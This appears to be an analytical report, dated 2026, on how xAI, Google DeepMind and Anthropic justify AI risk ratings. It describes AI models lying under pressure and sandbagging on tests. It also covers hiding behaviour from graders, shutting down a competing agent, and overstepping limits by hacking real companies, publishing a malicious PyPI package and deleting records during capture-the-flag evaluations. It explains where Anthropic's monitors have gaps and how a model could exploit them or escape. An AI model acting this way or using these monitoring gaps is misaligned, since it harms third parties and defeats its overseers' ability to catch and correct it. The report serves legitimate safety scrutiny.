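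MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The tester first records the model's answer in a situation where lying would be useful, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model that gives confused answers in the neutral setting has no consistent belief, so it can't count as lying on that question.

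The results below come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The Grok 4 figures are for the version xAI sells to developers.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 47% | 63% |
| The same, after xAI added an instruction to be honest | – | 21% | 54% |
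| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Obeys instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Political bias (0 is none, 1 is significant) | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Answers questions on virology experiments (VCT) | 60% | 54.5% | – |

Neither card mentions the limit, which comes from the framework. Grok 4 passes. Grok 4 Fast clearly fails without reasoning and passes only narrowly with it, given a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on 1,000 questions. xAI noted the higher rate in its card but still rated the model "low risk" overall, both for misuse by people and for loss of control.

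xAI might answer that the limit applies to the model's average behaviour. In that case, customers would have to use reasoning for more than 81% of their questions to bring the average below half. Nor would the instruction to be honest have solved the problem, because the rate without reasoning stays above half even with it. xAI left that instruction out of the prompt it gives Grok 4 Fast by default. It recommended instead that developers who need truthful answers add one themselves and keep reasoning on.

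The numerical limit is useful because anyone with the two documents can find the failure in a few minutes. But it is loose, and neither card explains why lying on almost half the questions is acceptable. The LessWrong post makes a more basic objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. MASK measures what a model says when someone gives it a reason to lie, not whether an agent would disable a monitor or copy itself to another computer.

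Other results can also change a great deal while the lying rate barely changes. The political bias score, for example, more than doubled between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning. On the virology test, Grok 4 scored 60% and human experts scored 22%. xAI responded with filters that block help with the critical steps in making a weapon, and noted that a high score shows greater ability to help with weapons but not necessarily greater risk. That is fair, but it means that no score in the cards determines the "low risk" conclusion, which xAI reached by judging the overall risk, much as Google does.

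xAI's reason for testing particular behaviours is that different disasters require different ones. A terrorist group making chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, whereas a rogue model trying to escape would need to manipulate people and hack systems. This is a good reason to run several tests, though it does not explain where any limit should lie.

### What changed in later Grok cards

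xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) kept the earlier arrangement, with sections on potential for abuse, worrying propensities and dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 the company issued a new policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which also provides for annual reviews. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April. It sorts the tests of behaviour under malicious use and loss of control, and assesses weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation separately.

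The lying test has changed too. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". Rates on the altered test cannot be compared with Grok 4's 43% or with the limit xAI set for the original.

The newest card appears to be xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August. Five days later the company corrected several of its results, including the one for MASK, and recorded the corrections in a changelog, which is good practice. Corrections matter more under a numerical limit, because a small error can turn a pass into a failure when the score is as close to the limit as Grok 4 Fast's was. Readers would need to check both the current framework and the version of the test before applying the old limit of one half to Grok 4.6.

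### Training to a published test

Once a company has promised to stay under a score on a named test, it has a reason to lower that score in whatever way is easiest. It could train the model on the test's questions, or on close imitations, until the model answers those honestly but still lies as often as before elsewhere. This can happen without the company intending it, because questions from a public benchmark can get into training data by accident and engineers work on whatever their managers measure.

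xAI's own experiment shows how easily the score moves. The honesty instruction told Grok 4 Fast to answer truthfully and, if someone asked for incorrect information, to remind the user briefly of the truth. That is close to the situation MASK sets up, and with reasoning on it cut the lying rate by more than half. If the instruction also makes the model more honest with customers, it is a real safeguard. The MASK score alone cannot show whether it does. Nothing in the cards suggests that xAI trained on MASK, and a company that had done so would probably have got a better result than 63%.

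Familiarity with a test undermines a measure of propensity more than a measure of capability. A model that has learned the "right" answers to a lying test looks safer than it is, whereas GPT-6 Astra, if it did know some of ExploitBench's flaws from training, looked more dangerous than it was. The danger with a cap on capability would be that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test without removing the ability.

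An outside body could keep the questions secret and publish only the scores, but readers would then have to trust that body. Google leaves its alert thresholds out of the framework, but this offers no such protection, because the people who train Gemini work for the same company as the people who test it. Google's mix of evidence probably helps more, because it is harder to train a model to satisfy several tests and a group of experts than one list of questions.

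### Whether a reader could reach the same verdict

Readers can use published figures to check whether a model meets xAI's limit on lying, but not to derive Google DeepMind's or xAI's overall conclusions. For one mode of Grok 4 Fast, this check gives a less favourable result than xAI's own assessment.

Google now publishes far more than it used to. In 2025, its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The Argon report has 217 pages, but length doesn't make a verdict reproducible. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how developers compress internal results into labels and summaries. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google spread its safety claim across a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods.

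A cautious verdict is easy to accept because it requires only enough evidence to doubt that Argon is safely below the level. The claim that Google's safeguards are sufficient is much harder to check. According to thezvi, Google keeps its description of them vague to protect trade secrets.

Some questions also have no suitable benchmark. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its assessment of Argon, although AI was beginning to automate parts of the work. One of Google's critical levels depends on whether AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates, and the best evidence for that is in the company's own records. Using a score on a public test instead would make the verdict easier to check but probably less accurate. To check Google's reasoning, an outsider would need both the rate of progress Google measured and the rate it would count as substantial.

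## How Anthropic argues for an overall risk rating

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on judgement much as Google DeepMind does, but it writes that judgement out as a series of numbered claims. Readers can therefore see what the rating depends on and dispute individual claims. Unlike OpenAI's levels, Anthropic's labels refer to the catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards, across everything the company does with its models.

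### System cards and Risk Reports

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It released version 3 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In earlier versions, a model's abilities determined its safety level, and each level had set protections. Version 3 mostly drops the levels and calls for the company to make a strong argument that its models are safe, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

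Under the new policy, Anthropic still publishes a system card with each release. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report covering all of its models together, including those that only its own staff use. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and assesses security and safeguards as well as the models. For each threat, Anthropic considers how much risk it adds to what other developers' systems already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second assessment is a useful check, since the added risk could be small merely because other developers' systems are just as dangerous.

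When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it explains how the model changes the latest report's analysis. For an internal model, it must do this within 30 days of realising that the analysis needs updating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that it has no plans to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to a few trusted partners. Before staff could use Model 2 widely, Anthropic did a short formal review and tried the model in places with better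 controls. People who read only the system cards would not have known that Model 2 existed, although several of the dangers in the report begin with a model working inside the company.

A Risk Report doesn't determine whether a model can be released. thezvi criticises version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for this, and for letting Anthropic itself decide what counts as a good argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable. It says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able since April to request an outside review. The Trust did not request one for the August report.

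### What the labels mean

In February Anthropic rated four threats. It called the risk from automated research "very low". It called the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated new kinds of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic doesn't tie its risk labels to probabilities. thezvi sees no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and after reading the August argument about misalignment, he leaned towards "medium" where Anthropic chose "low". A label can also stay the same when the risk rises, as happened with Mythos Preview in April.

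Anthropic seems to have mixed up its own labels once. In a June copy of the system card for Mythos 5, it wrote that alignment risk "remains" low. In a July copy, it changed "low" to "very low" and left the rest of the sentence the same. The July wording is probably a correction, since the earlier ratings were "very low". But without a definition to check against, a reader of the June copy could not have spotted the mistake.

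Anthropic comes closest to defining its ratings in two examples in the February report. It would consider serious harm from sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic has since moved towards the second example. thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review.

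Anthropic does give numbers for new biological weapons. It puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance of use after a success at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, corresponds to ten such groups. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, and no published rule connects the range to the word "low". thezvi thinks even the top of the range is too low, given the historical record of states attempting such weapons.

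### The claims about misalignment

In August Anthropic rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low, up from very low in February. It counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how Claude should behave. This definition excludes honest mistakes, whereas the February threat included harm that a model did inadvertently. The rating therefore rose even though the threat it covers is narrower. thezvi thinks the narrowing is a mistake, because most of what went wrong in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to the task OpenAI's agents were pursuing.

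Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could put back doors in code or poison training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decision-making in major governments.

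For these pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment into the known and the unknown. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards miss

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
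|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is missing from the table because it supports most of the other claims. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. In tests, the models were bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping a plan out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to misbehave. A model with these weaknesses would leave traces if it schemed, so Anthropic can treat the absence of traces as evidence that the model isn't scheming.

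thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but a model with strong covert capabilities might also conceal them in the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a related objection to Anthropic's alignment tests. One way to check a test is to plant misaligned behaviour in a similar model and see whether the test catches it. Redwood argues that neither such exercises nor current capability tests strongly support the claim that the alignment tests are reliable. It also makes a point in Anthropic's favour: coherent misaligned goals may not survive training at all unless the model has strong covert capabilities.

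Claim 2 concerns the misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen. The company considers it worrying but not catastrophic, because the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish their tasks and showed no sign of other goals. The evidence is incomplete, because sandbagging is inherently hard to detect and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report.

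Anthropic gives several reasons for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It trained its earlier models in similar ways and found no pervasive misalignment in them. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice, although Anthropic is less confident about this since the Hugging Face incident. It also thinks a model is highly unlikely to misbehave in deployment without showing any sign of it in training, and it considers its alignment assessment robust. thezvi accepts the conclusion because testers would probably notice misbehaviour that appeared almost everywhere, but he doubts that the assessment is as robust as Anthropic believes.

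Anthropic gives the same reasons for Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence because testers have fewer chances to see rare behaviour. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. thezvi calls these arguments weak, since they are mostly an appeal to experience. The model might also misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case more tests would not help.

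Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably stop the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. The argument is that a model would have to make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic is watching, and that the company would notice at least one and act. Even if monitoring had only a 5% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

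But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that can tell where the monitoring has gaps could make all 50 attempts there. According to thezvi, Anthropic admits that its monitors miss some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. One monitor samples a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two test cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic later extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

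Having repeated chances to catch a model does not help if it copies itself to an outside computer, because the first successful copy may be irreversible. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and contain such a model before it did catastrophic harm. thezvi finds this part of the claim the least convincing and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

In Claim 6, which is weaker, Anthropic thinks it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if pervasive misalignment did exist. thezvi disagrees, because undetected pervasive misalignment would mean that the company's tests had already failed badly. Anthropic relies much more on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely.

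### How the claims combine

Anthropic combines these judgements in words. The example below uses invented numbers to show how they combine. It measures risk as a percentage of one catastrophe and counts the harm from pervasive misalignment, for which there is no estimate, as a full catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 0.25% |
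| Unknown and pervasive | 1% × 100% × 30% = 0.3% | 10% × 100% × 90% = 9% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 5% × 50% = 2.5% |
| Total | 0.8% | 11.75% |

In the middle column, a "very unlikely" and a "somewhat unlikely" multiply to 0.3%, and the total stays under 1%. Multiplying them is valid only if the factors fail independently, and these don't. If a model can hide what it is doing, the tests are less likely to reveal its misalignment and the monitors are less likely to catch its actions, so the total is almost fifteen times as high. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should expect a risk of about 1.9%, more than double the figure for someone who is certain. Claim 1 therefore matters most, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail without it.

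The table covers only misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways, so two more risks have to be added. Anthropic's argument for Claim 7, that the pathways cover the important dangers, is essentially that it thought carefully and found these. thezvi considers this insufficient, because the company had the eight dangers in mind when it designed its defences. A fairer test would use dangers the designers had not considered, because an unexpected failure would be one of those.

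Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that a back door is hard to hide from its current checks and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that a person might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and get a much worse result than intended.

Claim 8 also limits the overall label. If engineered misalignment alone poses a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low", because a sum can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" label, and that it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. thezvi points out the inconsistency. The "low" label is consistent with Anthropic's claims, but the reason for ruling out "very low" should have been Claim 8 rather than uncertainty.

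### The rating for automated research

Anthropic's other worry about autonomy is that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can control it. The policy's threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of progress from its rate before AI began to help. Anthropic treats this as an early warning. It most fears a self-reinforcing process equivalent to a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

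Anthropic rates the present risk as low, with less confidence than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as unchanged, although the summary of the February report rated the risk "very low". Anthropic may have revised that section between the two reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* calls the February rating reasonable but the evidence for it inadequate.

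Confidence fell because the best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure how much more they can do. When models failed at many research tasks, Anthropic could cite those failures as proof that models couldn't replace its researchers. Now it has to rely more on harder tests and on staff opinion, which is not very reassuring. As thezvi reads the report, substantial numbers of engineers think models could fully replace junior employees within several months.

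One of the harder tests is CoBench. Anthropic collected real technical problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had since solved. The model has to find the root cause of each. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and it believes that a model able to stand in fully for its research staff would score about 85%. thezvi gives these scores from the report:

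| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Mark for replacing research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is still 22 points short, which supports Anthropic's view that it can't replace the research staff. But the filter makes the scores hard to interpret. It removed the problems that suited Mythos Preview best, so that model's 54.8% understates its ability relative to the other two. Mythos 5 still did worse, which suggests the test measures something other than general ability or the scores are noisy. Model 2 would presumably also score above 62.8% on the unfiltered set.

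The choice of 85% as the threshold is also a judgement. Research involves choosing what to work on and noticing that something is wrong, as well as finding the cause of a fault that someone has already solved. A model could therefore score above 85% and still be a poor researcher, or score well below it and still speed up research a great deal if people did the parts it was bad at.

Anthropic also tracks its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from many benchmarks. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on this index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't aim for a wide range of general skills. If so, a general index could miss the models that matter most for this threat.

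The index is Anthropic's main evidence about the pace of progress. The Mythos models arrived several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause the jump, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. The company says Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code it merges and makes its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). thezvi has trouble reconciling this acceleration with the fairly straight line on the graph. One possible explanation is that progress is getting harder as AI helps more. In that case, the pace could look normal while the company came to depend on its models for most of the work, and a warning threshold based on pace would be crossed late.

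### Evaluation awareness and other admitted limits

Anthropic acknowledges many weaknesses in its argument. Besides its doubts about Claim 1, it worries that a larger model's abilities and propensities could change suddenly, which would make experience with earlier Claude models a poor guide. Its report covers only models that already exist.

Anthropic also admits to several errors in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades it receives. Anthropic tries to keep the model's written reasoning from affecting those grades, since the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns good grades but no longer shows what it is doing. Because of the errors, the reasoning affected the grades in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less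 useful for monitoring, though it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The errors weaken Claims 1 and 5, which depend on reading the model's reasoning.

Evaluation awareness, a more general problem, can make a model look safer than it is in a test of behaviour, or less capable than it is if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The model might be reluctant to act dishonestly, even in a test of how well it can deceive, or it might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to do badly.

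An experiment in the August report shows that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about a test. Anthropic trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, and the model then cheated more often on ImpossibleCode, a programming test. When the researchers presented the same exercise as a test of cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for restraint. The new description made no significant difference to the model before this training.

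Anthropic claims that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. How much it does so depends on how a misaligned model would respond to recognising the assessment. Suppose that 2% of models are secretly misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the assessment 95% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of misalignment from 2% to about 0.4%. If misaligned models recognise the assessment and pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 1.9%, so the testers learn almost nothing. Measuring awareness in ordinary, well-behaved models doesn't show how a misaligned model would respond. thezvi likewise argues that awareness undermines the tests far more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

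Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. It has made its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on tests, such as monitoring in actual use. This is sensible because a model can't dismiss real work as a test, but the model may also understand how the monitoring works. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring. None named the ones that worried Anthropic, which is reassuring only if the models answered candidly.

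## How incidents changed Anthropic's rating in August 2026

Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026. It then announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In its second Risk Report, three weeks after the system card, it rated the risk "low".

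| Date in 2026 | Event | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real computer during a test, and nobody notices | – |
| February | First Risk Report | Very low |
| 24 July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | – |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports another incident, from its own tests | – |
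| 14 August | Second Risk Report | Low |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January attack | – |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

A few weeks before Anthropic gave its February rating, one of its models broke into a third party's computer, but the company did not find out until August. The second Risk Report covers models up to 15 July but takes account of incidents that Anthropic discovered later. Anthropic searched for them because of a similar incident at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*.

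### Four break-ins during tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions didn't say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

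Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) treats the case of Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model found instructions in the exercise to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

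In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into several outside accounts. It had inferred that it was working on a replica of the entire internet, and it stopped when it identified the internet as real.

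According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the January attack began when the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried eight times to quit, could not, and looked for another way to finish. It found someone else's computer, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic is less worried about this case because the model first tried to stop. However, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning steps that the computer might belong to an unrelated party.

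### From operational failure to misalignment

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the simulation. The company wrote to Congress in similar terms. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

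By September the company had decided that Claude's writing did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript (the record of everything it wrote and did), changed the evidence it saw, and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, the stronger signs should have stopped it. Separate copies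 of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the history, were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It correctly identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. The internal research model stopped its attack, but this looks partly like luck, because it continued in most reruns.

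Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. This fits recklessness much better than a plan to escape or seize control. But Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its internal computations also weakly suggested that it sometimes overstated its confidence. These findings make its account of its motives less reliable, but they don't show that it was scheming.

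The change of explanation matters for the rating because the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. If the models had sincerely believed that everything around them was simulated, much of what they did would not have counted as misalignment. Under the September explanation, it does count. The case for raising the rating was therefore stronger a month after Anthropic raised it, but Anthropic still rated the risk "low" in the Opus 5.5 card in late September.

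### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by checking about 141,000 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose any incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missed runs, which included the Opus 4.6 attack, in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

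The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training exercises and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A search like this provides a denominator, the number of runs in which an incident could have turned up. Counts drawn from the press lack one, because they include only harm that somebody noticed and a journalist reported. Such a count would have missed the January attack for seven months. It can also rise without any new harm. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news articles, labelled coverage of the August Risk Report an incident or hazard in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026).

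A denominator is useful only if it counts the relevant runs. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, six of which were in the first scan. The last row of the table below comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

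| Runs or transcripts counted | Total | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity test runs in Anthropic's first scan | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access in the wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| The UK institute's runs of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

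Most of the 481 million transcripts probably come from work in which Claude had no open connection or no reason to attack anything. Including them makes the incidents look extremely rare, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to what Claude would do in the next misconfigured hacking test. The UK figure is closer to a propensity, since the model could have done harm in every run. But it covers only one model in one exercise, and the institute's runs may have included milder actions than Anthropic's break-ins.

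The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. The complaint is fair, because how to interpret a rate of 1 in 23,500 depends on whether most of the runs used Mythos 5 or much weaker models. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there were others.

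The wider search is more thorough, and it found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and the designers of the wider search already knew what these four looked like. Using Claude as the reviewer is another weakness. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

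A developer that searches its records for incidents also looks worse than one that doesn't. The August report somewhat reassured thezvi, even though he found some of it alarming, because Anthropic had disclosed so much that it could have kept private. A reader who only compared the number of incidents at different companies would draw the opposite conclusion.

### New models or new evidence

Nearly all of the change in Anthropic's rating between 24 July and 14 August came from new evidence about models it already had. According to the August report, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because of the incidents, so new models alone would not have changed the label. The report's main argument concerns Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low" in July, and the unreleased Model 2, which is only somewhat more capable.

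New models matter more over the longer period since February. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 in June, and that model behaved worse than the others. In a simulation of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are uncertain because the models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. But if Mythos 5 did make Anthropic's models more dangerous, the risk had already risen by June and the rating did not reflect it until August.

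*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, from the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia, instead attributes the higher rating mainly to how Mythos 5 behaved in controlled tests, and only partly to cybersecurity results. In one test, the model shut down an agent competing with it in a shared workspace. It also hid bad behaviour from the people or software grading it. This behaviour would also be evidence about an existing model, but it fits less well with the reason Anthropic gave.

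One could object that the incidents should not have changed the rating, because Anthropic's labels describe the risk that remains after safeguards, and these models were running without their usual ones. Anthropic replayed the three main incidents and found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, as would its new live monitors. Ordinary customers were probably in little more danger than the earlier rating implied.

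The objection is weaker for misuse of the models' abilities inside Anthropic, where most of the dangers in the misalignment argument begin. A model under test can do real damage there before any customer has it. Anthropic had relied on its pre-release alignment assessment to reveal severe misalignment, but admits that the assessment did not reveal this behavior. The assessment had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. This is a good reason not to lower the rating again just because newer models do better on the tests that Anthropic built after the incidents.

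Anthropic's risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose without any change in the models, though to no higher than "low". ai.rud.is attributes the rise to the discovery of a gap in the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that these filters were off for 133 million chats by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report came out during that period, so Anthropic had rated the risk on the false assumption that the safeguard was fully working.

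### METR's review of the misalignment rating

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report, on very different terms.

| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Non-public information |
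| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Some of the key evidence in METR's accompanying study |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Low |
| METR's main disagreement | The methodology | Whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold |

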